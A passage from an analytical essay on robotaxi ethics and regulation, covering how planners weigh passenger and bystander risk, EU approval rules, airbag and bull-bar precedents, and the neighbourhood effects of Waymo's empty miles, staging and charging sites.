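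It slowed the car very little. At the T-junctions, the car covered about 1% less distance than under the egoistic version. At the merges, it travelled nearly 2% further when others could predict it well, because it could take narrower gaps, and about 1% less when they could not.

The altruistic version did worst, putting the car at much greater risk without reliably making other people safer than the collective version did. At the T-junctions, when others found the car hard to predict, the altruistic version covered 11% less distance and still came closer to other vehicles on average. An operator that wants to protect people outside should therefore be wary of setting the passengers' weight to zero.

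These results show that a car can sometimes make others noticeably safer with only a small disadvantage to itself, but not how many injuries a real fleet would prevent. The road users in the simulation never reacted to the car, whereas a real driver may brake when a car cuts in, or may learn that it always yields and push in front. The researchers also set other people's uncertainty by hand, since models that predict it are still at an early stage. They based their measure of severity on collision energy rather than medical records.

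The percentages may be a poor guide to the risk to someone on foot, because freeways have few pedestrians or cyclists and the merge and T-junction examples involve other vehicles. To check, an operator would need measured injury rates for each type of road user. Whether an 8% increase in passengers' risk is justified is a moral question that no simulation can answer.

### What surveys have found

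*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, is the best-known study of public opinion on this question. It reports six online surveys with 1,928 participants in the United States. In one, 182 people considered a car that could either kill ten pedestrians or swerve and kill its only passenger. About 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger.

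The participants were much less keen to buy such a car. In another survey, 259 people imagined riding with a family member and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. In a third survey, with 393 people, the median was 59 for a car without government rules on the matter and 21 if the government required it to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a requirement could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

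Edmond Awad and colleagues studied similar questions on a far larger scale with the Moral Machine, an online game they described in *Nature* in 2018. Each scene showed a car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, and the player chose who would die. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players spared the young over the old by 49 percentage points and larger groups over smaller ones by 51. They spared pedestrians over passengers by only about 10 points, and this preference was about the same in all three cultural groups the researchers identified. The players chose to take part and were mostly young, male and educated, so the sample does not represent any country's population.

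Later researchers challenged both studies. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) gave people a third option, to treat the two sides equally, and most of them took it when the sides differed in traits such as age or gender. People may therefore have seemed willing to rank others largely because the game forced them to. Rose Martin, Petko Kusev and Paul van Schaik (2021) found that the gap between what people approved of and what they would buy disappeared when the description made clear that a buyer could be a pedestrian as well as a passenger.

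A more basic problem is that both studies told participants exactly who would die. Björn Meder and colleagues (2019) replaced the certainty of death with known or unknown probabilities, in two experiments with 1,638 people. Participants tended to regard braking in lane as a reasonable default, even when swerving would have caused less expected harm. Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl (2024) came closest to testing the choice between the truck and the cyclist. They had people in a representative German survey adjust how an automated car drove in everyday traffic. Participants were willing to take on some risk themselves to benefit others.

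The last of these results deserves more weight in setting fleet policy than the 2016 surveys, because it concerns a choice the cars actually make. But all of this evidence is about what people say they would do. Few of Waymo's passengers can know how its planner weighs their safety against a cyclist's. Their decision to ride probably depends far more on price and waiting time.

### Whether a company may favour its customers

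In 2016 Christoph von Hugo, then a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, told *Car and Driver* that if an automated car could be certain of saving only one person, it should "save the one in the car." After a public outcry, the company said the magazine had misquoted him and that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh lives. Many people nonetheless find the view natural. Passengers have entrusted their safety to the company, as they would to an airline, and the company has no such arrangement with people outside the car.

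American law gives this view some support. California requires anyone who carries people for payment to use "the utmost care and diligence" for their safety, a stricter duty than drivers normally owe to others on the road. This duty probably applies to robotaxis as it does to taxis. But it doesn't permit a carrier to move danger onto someone else, for example by driving a bus onto the pavement to spare the passengers a jolt.

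The business ethicist Kenneth Goodpaster argued in 1991 that investors can't ask managers to do on their behalf what they could not ethically do themselves. The same reasoning applies to customers. A driver may protect themselves to some extent, and nobody blames them for flinching away from a truck. A company acting for that person might inherit this permission, but it can't inherit more than the person had. The company also has less of an excuse, because it makes the choice in an office months beforehand.

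The argument from adoption is that if passengers avoid cars that don't favour them, more people will keep driving themselves, and people outside may end up worse off. Suppose a million trips by human drivers expose people outside to 10 units of risk, a million by an impartial fleet to 2, and a million by a fleet that favours passengers to 3. If the impartial fleet attracts 40% of trips, the average is 6.8 units per million. The fleet that favours passengers would have to attract about 46% to do as well. That is a fairly small increase, so the argument could succeed if passengers knew about the policy and chose on that basis, but at present they don't know about it. The argument also fails for trips that people would otherwise have made by bus or on foot, because the fleet then adds danger instead of replacing a worse driver.

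The main argument against favouring passengers is that people outside did not agree to the trip and gain nothing from it. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues that choosing to use a self-driving vehicle, when reasonable alternatives exist, usually makes the user liable for some of the danger it creates, so the vehicle should shift risk from bystanders to its users if other things are equal. Brian Berkey, who works on business ethics, argues more moderately that fairness in distributing risk forbids companies to favour their own passengers systematically over people in other vehicles. Joseph Heath's theory of business ethics supports a similar conclusion. It holds that companies should not profit from market failures, and a risk that a company imposes on strangers without paying for it is a textbook externality.

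One defence of favouring passengers is that most people are both passengers and pedestrians over a lifetime. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, holds that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A cyclist who often takes robotaxis might accept a slight bias towards passengers on those terms, but a child who never rides in one, or someone who can't afford to, has no reason to. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable default, and an operator that wants to favour passengers should have to give its reasons.

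The conflict largely disappears when the car is empty. Waymo's cars drive many miles without a rider, and on those miles the company can give passenger risk zero weight. In the lane example, an empty car would then drive near the truck. Empty cars would collide with trucks more often, causing repair bills and some danger to other traffic, but they would injure fewer cyclists. An operator whose empty cars drive exactly like its occupied ones misses an easy improvement in safety.

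### German and European law

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry and chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, published 20 rules for automated driving. When an accident is unavoidable, Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although it allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. The commission suggested that such programming could be justified if it lowered the risk to every road user equally. Under the same rule, people who help create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who don't.

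Germany's 2021 Act on autonomous driving turned part of this into law. A driverless car must have an accident-avoidance system that gives the highest priority to human life. If the system can't avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh the lives by personal characteristics. The Act has no separate clause on passengers and people outside.

The European Union added one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving the ADS of a fully automated vehicle. Three clauses in its Annex II concern who bears the risk in an emergency:

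| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 2.1.1.1 | If a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable, the ADS must not apply any weighting by personal characteristics |
| 2.1.1.2 | The ADS must not subordinate the protection of people outside the vehicle to the protection of those inside |
| 2.1.2 | The strategy for avoiding or reducing collisions should take the vulnerability of road users into account |

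Clause 2.1.1.2 prohibits an operator from ranking outsiders' lives below passengers', but it does not prohibit the reverse. The third clause is weaker than the other two because it uses "should" where they use "shall".

The current consolidated text dates from March 24, 2026, when *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) took effect. That amendment changed some definitions and parts of Annex III, and added an annex on automated valet parking. It did not change Annex II, so all three clauses still apply. The valet parking annex caps speed at 30 km/h and requires the car to avoid every collision with anyone on or crossing its path, which is realistic only because the cars are so slow.

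The clauses apply to few vehicles so far. Apart from valet parking, the EU approves fully automated vehicles only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The regulation doesn't cover driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's supervised software. Britain, no longer bound by EU rules, has a draft principle on disproportionate risk.

### What the clauses require of a planner

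The clauses seem to be written for software that knowingly selects a victim, whereas a planner compares small risks to several people. Official guidance doesn't explain how to apply the clauses to a planner. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), which the Commission's research centre prepared with national experts, offers no guidance on the paragraph that contains them. Neither does a second addendum (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025).

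It is unclear when the clauses apply. They come under a heading on critical traffic scenarios and emergency operation, so an operator could argue that they don't cover ordinary lane position. But clause 2.1.1.1 refers to an unavoidable "risk" to human life, and every position between the truck and the cyclist involves such a risk. If the clauses covered only the last second before a crash, a fleet could routinely pass close to cyclists and would have to treat everyone equally only when it was too late to matter. The broader reading fits the clauses' purpose better, though no court has had to choose between the two.

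Clause 2.1.1.2 could then require either equal weights or equal risk. With equal weights, a given amount of expected harm counts the same whoever suffers it. In the example, the car keeps to the middle, and the cyclist still faces twice the passenger's risk. Equal risk would require the car to move closer to the truck, which would raise the total expected harm. Equal weights seem the better interpretation, because the clause concerns how the system prioritizes protecting people, and a cyclist is more fragile than a passenger under any policy. This reading also fits clause 2.1.2 on vulnerability, since a planner that estimates harm properly already gives more room to someone who isn't enclosed in a vehicle.

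The responsibility discount might break the rule. Suppose the planner counts the risk to a pedestrian who crosses illegally at half its value and the risk to a passenger at full value. Crossing illegally isn't a personal characteristic, so clause 2.1.1.1 doesn't forbid the discount. But a person outside the car then counts for less than a person inside it, which looks very much like subordination. An operator could avoid the problem by applying the discount only between people outside the car.

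Personal characteristics are harder to separate from good driving than the law suggests. A car should slow down near children because they may run into the road, so its software has to recognise children. This changes the estimated probability of a collision, not the value placed on the child's life, so it should be lawful. Age could also enter the estimate of harm, since an 80-year-old is more likely to die from a given impact than a 30-year-old. The car would then give older people more room, which is arguably a response to either their vulnerability or a personal characteristic. The Munich researchers avoided the question by leaving age out.

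A fleet can also protect people unequally without weighting them differently. Researchers at King's College London tested eight pedestrian-detection programs and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. A planner can't give weight to a child it hasn't detected, so a reviewer who checks only the cost function would overlook the problem. The test used research software, and commercial cars with lidar and radar may do much better.

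The EU's overall safety test could also miss unequal treatment. The regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparing the overall risk to occupants and other road users with that of a manually driven vehicle. Its indicative benchmark is one death per 10 million hours of operation. A fleet of 4,000 cars driving 16 hours a day would reach that level with about 2.3 deaths a year, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians. If authorities apply the test to everyone's combined risk, a fleet could pass by making passengers much safer and cyclists slightly less safe.

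Authorities can look deeper because manufacturers must keep their safety analysis open for inspection, including their analysis of how the system makes decisions in emergencies. A reviewer can ask for the weights the planner gives to harm to passengers and to people outside, and for its choices in many simulated scenes. One scene is not enough, because a planner that gives passengers twice the weight of cyclists takes the same middle position in the example as an impartial one. Their choices differ only in scenes where the tradeoff is steeper or shallower.

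For a single neural network without readable weights, the reviewer can compare paired scenes, such as one where a child crosses and one where an adult crosses with exactly the same movements. If the car's path differs, the operator should explain whether the network predicted that the two people would behave differently or valued them differently.

### A proposal to count animals

In May 2026 the advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed that the UN's new rules for automated driving systems include animals in the definition of "other road user". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the experts replied that the draft already treated animals as relevant, since one annex describes their behavior in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The experts deferred the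 proposal to a July meeting in Brussels. The UN forum adopted the rules before that meeting, on June 24, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

Two related proposals would change only the guidance. One, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, adds animals to the examples of what a car may meet in test scenarios. The other, according to GlobalAutoRegs, lists animals and children as safety-relevant objects, including when they are under the vehicle. In October 2025, for example, a Waymo in San Francisco killed KitKat, a well-known neighbourhood cat that the company said had darted under the car as it pulled away.

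Limiting the definition to animals above a certain size easily meets the insect objection, but deciding how much an animal should count is harder. The German commission wanted cars to accept harm to animals if this prevents injury to people. Applied strictly, this rule would stop a car from braking hard for a dog if braking had any chance of hurting a passenger's neck. A planner needs a weight for the dog, even if it is far smaller than the weight for a person. Guidance on test scenarios would make operators check that their cars detect animals, but would let them choose the weight.

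### Airbags and bull bars

Carmakers and regulators have divided risk between groups of people before, and American airbags are a clear case. In the 1980s most Americans did not wear seat belts, so the federal standard tested whether a car could protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash into a barrier. An airbag had to inflate with great force to catch an unbelted adult in time, and that force could kill a child or a small adult sitting close to it, even in a minor crash.

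NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. Most were passengers, and more than 90% of those passengers were infants and children. Many were not properly belted. NHTSA credits airbags with saving tens of thousands of lives over a slightly longer period, so a reviewer who looked only at the total effect would have approved the design.

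In 1997 NHTSA let manufacturers use less forceful airbags, and in 2000 it required tests with dummies representing small women, children and infants. Carin Olson and colleagues (2006) compared people in the same crashes and found that both generations of airbag reduced adults' risk of death by about 10%, but the newer ones added much less danger for young children. Much of the harm to children could therefore have been avoided with little loss of protection for adults. The harm continued for years partly because the required test didn't include a child dummy. Fleet operators could make the same mistake if their simulated scenes contain mostly cars.

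Bull bars, rigid metal bars that protect the front of a vehicle, moved risk from the people inside to people outside. Many owners of off-road cars in European cities fitted them for their looks. In a collision with a pedestrian, the bar concentrates the force, often at the height of a child's head. The Transport Research Laboratory estimated in 1996 that bull bars caused two or three extra deaths and about 40 extra serious injuries a year in Britain, though nobody could identify which victims would have survived without the bar.

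European regulators acted on the statistical evidence anyway. Carmakers agreed to stop fitting rigid bull bars to new vehicles, and a 2005 directive required any bar on sale to pass impact tests with models of a pedestrian's leg and head. Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) have since used bull bars as an analogy for automated driving, because a planner that favours its passengers can shift risk in the same statistical way. The regulators' approach would be harder to apply to software, because an operator can change its planner's weights after approval. A laboratory can test a bull bar once, but a fleet would need a similar test with each significant update.

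## Choosing routes, waiting places and empty trips

A robotaxi affects people even when it poses no crash risk. It makes noise, takes up road and kerb space, and shines its headlights into bedrooms. The operator's dispatch and routing software determines which streets get most of this, largely through where it sends each car between passengers.

### What dispatch software counts

*Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao, 2026) models a fleet manager who decides whether each car, after a trip, should wait where it is, drive empty to a busier district, or return to a depot to charge. The manager maximises profit, meaning fares minus the cost of moving empty cars. Battery charge matters because a car with a range of 250 miles can run down in about six hours of continuous city driving and may need to visit a depot several times a day. In the model, each location has a charge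 level below which a car should return to the depot, and this level can be fairly high near the depot. In a case study using New York taxi records, taking charge into account raised profit by at least 10.5%.

The model has no term for effects on people who live along the route. An operator that followed it would send extra traffic through the streets around its depot, because recharging early adds little to a trip there, without considering whether the traffic disturbs the neighbours' sleep.

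The same thing happens with waiting places, as an invented example shows. A car has dropped off a passenger at 11 p.m. and will probably get its next request in 18 minutes. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) gives roughly that figure as the average gap between Waymo's trips in California at the end of 2025. Driving costs 40 cents a mile, and the operator values each minute saved in reaching the next customer at 30 cents.

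| Choice | Driving | Parking | Reaching the next customer | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at a free kerb outside a house | $0 | $0 | 4 minutes, $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Circle at 12 mph | 3.6 miles, $1.44 | $0 | 4 minutes, $1.20 | $2.64 |
| Drive 1.5 miles to a paid car park | $0.60 | $1.00 | 7 minutes, $2.10 | $3.70 |

The car waits outside the house. If the city bans waiting there, the car starts circling, which is probably worse for the street as a whole. It would go to the car park instead of circling only if a city charge, or a penalty the operator wrote into its own software, added about 50 cents to the cost of each empty mile. If the city charged for the kerb instead of banning waiting, the operator would pay up to $1.44 to keep the car there rather than have it circle.

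Millard-Ball (2019), in *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*, predicted a worse version of this problem, in which circling driverless cars have a reason to seek out congested streets because driving slowly uses less energy and covers fewer miles. In the paper's example, circling at 6 mph would cost only 72 cents. Millard-Ball was mainly concerned with privately owned cars and expected shared fleets to cause less of the problem, since a taxi spends more of its day carrying people.

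### A routing example

Suppose 1,000 cars an hour travel between two places, by either a main road or a side street. The main road always takes 20 minutes. The side street takes 20 minutes multiplied by the share of the cars that use it, so it takes 2 minutes with 100 cars and 20 minutes with all 1,000. The economist Arthur Pigou published a problem of this kind in 1920.

If each driver minimises their own time, everyone uses the side street, because it is never slower than the main road. Everyone's trip then takes 20 minutes, and the side street saves no one any time.

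A planner who wants to minimise total travel time would count the delay each car causes others. With x cars on the side street, the trip takes x/50 minutes. One more car spends x/50 minutes there and slows each of the x other cars by 1/50 of a minute, so it adds x/25 minutes to the total. On the main road it would add 20 minutes. The two are equal when x is 500.

The same calculation can include harm to residents of the side street. If each passing car does them harm equal to 8 minutes of a traveller's time, one more car adds x/25 + 8 minutes, which equals 20 when x is 300.

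| Cars on the side street | Time on the side street | Total travel time | Cost to residents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20,000 min | 0 | 20,000 min |
| 300 | 6 min | 15,800 min | 2,400 min | 18,200 min |
| 500 | 10 min | 15,000 min | 4,000 min | 19,000 min |
| 1,000 | 20 min | 20,000 min | 8,000 min | 28,000 min |

A central operator that controls all 1,000 cars can choose any row of this table. Drivers who choose their own routes end up in the last row unless their incentives change. For example, a toll on the side street worth 10 minutes of their time would result in 500 cars using it, and a toll worth 14 minutes would result in 300.

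Reducing traffic on the side street from 500 cars an hour to 300 adds less than a minute to the average traveller's trip. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the figure of 8 minutes a car, which no traffic sensor can measure. At 30 cents a minute, it comes to $2.40 a car, or 4 cents for each of 60 residents. Someone who thinks this too high for a weekday afternoon might think it too low at three in the morning. At 16 minutes a car, the best number of cars on the side street falls to 100 an hour, and at 20 minutes or more it falls to zero.

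The operator also has to treat its passengers unequally. When 300 cars take the side street, their passengers arrive in 6 minutes, while passengers in the other 700 cars take 20. If the software rotates the fast route among customers, each averages 15.8 minutes over many trips, which is better than the 20 minutes everyone takes when all the cars use the side street. But a passenger who can see the faster route on a phone may still be unhappy about being sent on the slower one.

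A fleet rarely controls every car on the road. Suppose it has 400 of the 1,000 cars, and the other 600 belong to drivers who all take the side street. A fleet that counted only its own passengers' time would send 200 cars there, bringing the street's total to 800. A fleet that also counted other people's time and the effect on residents would send none, but the street would still carry 600 cars, and the fleet's customers would take longer on the main road while everyone else arrived in 12 minutes. The operator therefore has little commercial reason to keep its cars off the side street.

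Today's robotaxi fleets make little difference to traffic on a busy road because they are such a small share of it. In a cul-de-sac at six in the morning, though, a fleet may be nearly all the traffic, which gives its operator almost complete control over it.

### How much of the driving is empty

California requires robotaxi companies to report their mileage in three parts: waiting for a request or repositioning, driving to a pickup, and carrying a passenger. Abdelhalim added up Waymo's reports from August 2023 to December 2025, which covered 86.3 million miles and 13.8 million trips. The cars had a passenger aboard for 53.6% of that distance and drove the remaining 40 million miles or so empty.

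The share of miles driven with a passenger rose from 36% in the first month to between 55% and 57% by mid-2025, then levelled off. Hubbard's figure for the third quarter of 2026 has nearly half the miles empty, which suggests no progress since. But empty miles per trip fell over the longer period, from about 5.1 to 2.8, as a bigger fleet put cars closer to customers.

Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, analysed the same reports for January 2024 to September 2025 and found that 44% of the miles were empty. Cars waiting for an assignment drove two-thirds of those empty miles, according to *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic* (2026). Operators have the most freedom to change this part of the driving, because no customer is waiting for the car.

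These shares are about the same as for Uber and Lyft, whose drivers have been estimated to cover more than 40% of their miles without a passenger. A robotaxi trip therefore adds little traffic if it replaces an Uber trip. If it replaces a trip in the passenger's own car, it increases the miles driven by nearly 80%, because at Waymo's late-2025 rate, every 10 miles with a passenger involve about 8 miles without one.

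The public reports do not show which neighbourhoods the empty miles are driven in. Waymo and other operators claim confidentiality for most of the data, and the only mileage still visible is a monthly total for the whole state. *Sharing economy in the era of full automation* (2026) suggests a possible pattern. In the on-demand fleet it analyses, the commercial area had the most empty vehicle hours in total, but the airport and the southern industrial and residential areas had the most per request, at about two hours. People in the outer districts would then see many idle cars for each ride they took. But those figures count an hour parked the same as an hour circling, and the pattern could be quite different in another city with other fares.

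### Surges on quiet streets

Residents have noticed empty miles mainly when the cars arrived in groups. On Saturday, November 15, 2025, Ben Baum counted about 50 passes by Waymos in an hour outside his house on South Court in Palo Alto, California. The cars sometimes came in lines of seven or eight, and they kept coming on Sunday morning. Baum told the Mountain View Voice (2025) that he complained to the city on Monday and that traffic was back to normal that afternoon. City staff saw no convoy, though they may have looked too late. On Tuesday, a reporter counted six Waymos in an hour on a neighbouring street.

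Waymo said that a temporary restriction it had placed on a nearby street had pushed its cars onto South Court, and that it had since removed the restriction. It also said that the cars were in normal service and disputed that they were empty, saying that tinted windows make passengers hard to see.

Six months later, residents of Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in northwest Atlanta, described a very similar problem. One told WSB-TV that 50 cars had come through between six and seven the previous morning. Another put a children's safety sign in the road to keep them out, and eight Waymos got stuck trying to turn round. The station's crew saw only one Waymo, around mid-morning, with a person in the driver's seat. Residents said they had contacted Waymo but got no answer. Waymo did not explain the cause but told the station it had "already addressed this routing behavior", a statement also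 reported in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, keep circling cul-de-sac* (2026).

The surges were almost certainly real. There were photographs or videos of the groups, and in both cities Waymo accepted that its routing had been unusual and changed it. But the exact numbers are doubtful, because both counts of 50 come from annoyed residents and neither reporter saw anything close to that.

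Waymo presumably never decided to send a stream of cars down either street. The Palo Alto surge was a side effect of a restriction it had set elsewhere, and the one in Atlanta looks like a fault. Cars that share one map and one formula all pick the same best-scoring street, much as three Waymos entered the same freeway closure near Burlingame.

Whatever faults caused the surges, they would have ended within minutes if the routing formula had contained a penalty that rose with each empty pass down a residential street, or a hard limit of perhaps five passes an hour. A reviewer of such a case should ask for the route weights the software used that day, including the weight it assigned to the street itself. If that weight was the same for the fiftieth car as for the first, fixing the map error removes only one of many possible triggers.

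### Waiting at the kerb

In Westchester, a part of Los Angeles near the airport, Waymo's cars parked between trips as the company intended, a practice the industry calls staging. Chuck Hudson, who has lived there for 16 years, said Waymos began parking outside his house in May 2026, six to twelve times a day and sometimes at one or two in the morning. Their headlights shone through his windows, and he could hear their reversing alerts from bed. Waymo said its cars park between trips "to reduce congestion and conserve energy" and to reach riders faster (Hayes, 2026, *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents*).

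The local councilmember, Traci Park, said the practice broke city law. Waymo stopped using Hudson's block, and Park said the company had agreed to stop staging anywhere in Westchester, but Hudson said nearby streets were still affected. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo robotaxis frustrate Los Angeles residents by taking parking spaces, blocking traffic* describes the same complaint in Ladera Heights, a few miles away. One Westchester resident, however, said the cars were usually "in and out" and didn't bother her.

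Some research supports Waymo's defence of staging. A team from Ajou University in South Korea and the University of California's Irvine and Berkeley campuses simulated a fleet of 1,700 robotaxis making 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. Autofleet, whose software the researchers used, reports that a complete ban on staging added more than 200,000 km to the fleet's daily travel, an increase of nearly 60%. Michael Hyland, who leads the work at Irvine, said that parking on the street cuts waiting times and congestion but "does, obviously, take up more parking spots" (Sun, *Dr. Michael Hyland In The News*).

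The 60% figure calls for some caution. Waymo funded the study, as the transport advocate Chris Kucera points out in a Streetsblog San Francisco opinion article, *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo* (2026). Waymo also supplied data for the study. Kucera called a ban on staging a strange comparison, because San Francisco doesn't have one. The result also depends on what the cars do instead of staging. An extra 200,000 km a day is nearly 120 km for each car, and an operator facing that much extra driving would surely rent some parking.

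The same study has a second result that is more useful to a city: banning staging only in residential areas and at metered spaces raised empty travel by just 5.4%. For a fleet that drives nearly half its miles empty, that would increase total driving by less than 3%. If the simulation is roughly right, Waymo could avoid staging cars near homes with little extra driving, and the energy savings it mentioned in Westchester do not depend much on using streets like Hudson's.

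Waymo says it already limits itself to one staged car per block. Kucera wanted cities to charge fleets for kerb space instead of reserving it for them, arguing that a modest fee would still cost the operator less than driving empty. In the waiting example, this is true for fees up to $1.44. But a fee compensates the city and not the person whose window faces the car, so a night-time limit near homes would still be worth having.

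### Charging sites

Charging concentrates a fleet's traffic even more than staging does, because the cars must keep returning to the same place. If 100 cars each visit a site three times a day, the street outside gets 600 extra passes, counting arrivals and departures.

In November 2024 Waymo began using two charging lots next to homes on Broadway in Santa Monica, California. The city received more than 40 complaints from at least 15 people. They described humming, workers' voices, flashing lights and dozens of Waymos an hour in the alley, and some neighbours reported as many as 85 reversing beeps in a row, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit*. In November 2025 the city council voted 6–0 to declare the lots a public nuisance and order them closed at night. Waymo kept them open and sued the city in December, and the city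 countersued a week later.

On July 27, 2026, a judge barred Waymo from operating the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the trial. The court found that the city was reasonably likely to win and that residents would suffer more than Waymo, which could still offer rides at night with cars charged during the day, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026). The judge accepted that both sides had tried to reduce the noise, lights and traffic but thought the nuisance remained, as Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo Santa Monica charging lots banned from overnight operations* reports.

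The ban lasted less than three weeks. An appeal court temporarily suspended it in August, and the city complained in *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction* (City of Santa Monica, 2026) that the court had not yet heard its side. In September the court extended the suspension until it decides the appeal. The order quoted in Hall's *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (2026) only pauses the injunction, although the article describes it as overturned. No court has yet decided whether the lots are a nuisance.

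Charging cars by day instead of by night takes them off the road when more people want them. An operator might then buy more cars, raise fares or move the night work to another site, which would add empty miles on other streets if it were further away. Some of the noise is also a safety measure, since US rules require electric cars to make a warning sound at low speed, including in reverse, so that pedestrians, especially blind ones, can hear them. Waymo therefore can't make its cars silent, but it can design a parking lot that they can enter and leave without reversing.

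A depot inside a building brings different problems. In 2025, Waymo took over two floors of the garage at Soma Grand, a San Francisco condominium. Residents said that lines of up to a dozen cars blocked the exit when the fleet left for the day, and that stuck cars held them up for 10 to 15 minutes. Waymo had provided free visitor parking and extra chargers, and had paid for two months of residents' parking. It withdrew many of the cars after The San Francisco Standard began asking questions, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving San Francisco Condo Residents Mad*. The residents' problems came from both a policy decision to use the garage and a driving fault that left cars stuck in it.

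### Earlier attempts to limit where traffic goes

Robotaxis are not the first service to move noise and traffic between neighbourhoods by changing a program or a procedure. Governments have tried several kinds of limit, with mixed results:

| Case | Limit | Who imposed it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonia, New Jersey, 2018 | No through traffic on about 60 side streets at rush hour | The borough council | A state judge struck it down the same year |
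| France, 2022 | Navigation services may not offer only routes that rely heavily on unsuitable minor roads | The national government, under a climate law | Apparently still in force, with little evidence about its effect |
| New York, 2019 | Ride-hail cars may cruise empty for at most 31% of their time in the core of Manhattan | The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission | A state judge annulled it before the full limit applied |
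| Phoenix, 2017 | Federal officials may not move flight paths without proper consultation and review | A federal appeals court | Held, and departing planes went back to routes like the old ones |
| Delivery drones | Number and hours of flights from each site | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), through environmental reviews | Generally held, but the FAA has approved most of what companies proposed |

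Leonia lies beside the approach to the George Washington Bridge into New York City. When traffic backed up, apps such as Waze and Google Maps sent commuters through its residential streets. In January 2018 the borough closed those streets to non-residents for several hours each morning and evening, with a $200 fine. A woman from a neighbouring town sued, and the state joined the challenge. In August the judge ruled that Leonia had needed approval from the state's transportation commissioner because the closures affected state highways. The ruling left open whether a town may ever reserve its streets this way, but the case showed how awkward it is to regulate thousands of drivers when a few companies' software chose their routes.

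The French rule applies directly to navigation software. A service that suggests a shortcut through a village must also offer a route that doesn't depend on such roads, but drivers remain free to take the shortcut. The rule would need rewriting for robotaxis, because the operator both proposes the route and drives it. A limit on the routes the cars take would be simpler to state and much easier to check.

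New York's cap on empty ride-hail driving was the closest precedent for limiting empty robotaxi trips. The commission had found that ride-hail cars in Manhattan south of 96th Street spent about 41% of their time without a passenger, and it wanted Uber and Lyft to reduce this to 31%. Uber sued, and in December 2019 the judge called the rule arbitrary and capricious, meaning that it lacked an adequate rational basis. A regulator that wants to cap empty driving therefore needs to justify the limit it chooses. It should also choose its measure carefully, because a company can lower its empty share by selling longer trips, such as freeway rides, without taking any empty cars off residential streets.

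The Phoenix case is the nearest parallel to the surges in Palo Alto and Atlanta. In September 2014 the FAA changed the routes for planes leaving the city's airport, as part of a national move to satellite navigation. The new system keeps planes on much narrower tracks, so fewer people live under a flight path, but those who do hear far more planes. In Phoenix, the change sent about 300% more aircraft over some historic neighbourhoods and parks. The FAA had concluded that the noise would not be significant, and had discussed the plan with junior airport staff but not with residents or elected officials. The appeals court found that the agency had acted arbitrarily and broken environmental and historic-preservation law, and in 2018 the FAA restored westward routes similar to the old ones. The court objected to how the FAA had made the decision, and did not rule that residents have a right to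 be free of aircraft noise.

The FAA must consider the environmental effects of a company's delivery drone flights before authorising them, whereas robotaxis generally get no such advance review. The assessment covers a stated number of flights a day, and a company that wants to fly more normally needs a new one. In 2024 Amazon sought to increase flights at its site in College Station, Texas, from 200 to 469 a day, and the mayor and many residents objected to the noise. Amazon closed the site in 2025, even though the FAA's original review had found no significant impact.

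The FAA's measure of noise helps explain that mismatch. The agency averages sound over 24 hours, with a penalty for night flights, and generally treats noise as significant only around homes where the average reaches 65 decibels. If each daytime flight delivered a total sound exposure of 75 decibels to a house below, it would take about 8,700 flights a day to reach the threshold, or one every six seconds for 15 hours. A household could be fed up long before that. The cap on the number of flights probably protects residents better than the noise threshold, and a cap on passes per street would have the same advantage for robotaxis.

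### Whether open streets make it fair

Operators and their supporters reply to all these complaints that public streets are open to everyone, so nobody is entitled to a quiet one, and that spreading traffic over more streets is fairer than concentrating it on a few. A reader of the Mountain View Voice put the first point well, asking whether Baum would call the city if the reader drove around his street a lot.

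Much of this is right. People who live on main roads already have the worst noise and air, and in many cities they are poorer than people on quiet streets and more likely to rent. Closures like Leonia's turn a public road into something close to a private one, while the residents who may still use it continue to drive through other people's towns. Some harms, such as particles from tyres and brakes, stay roughly the same when a car moves from one street to another, and for these the person on the main road has the better claim to relief.

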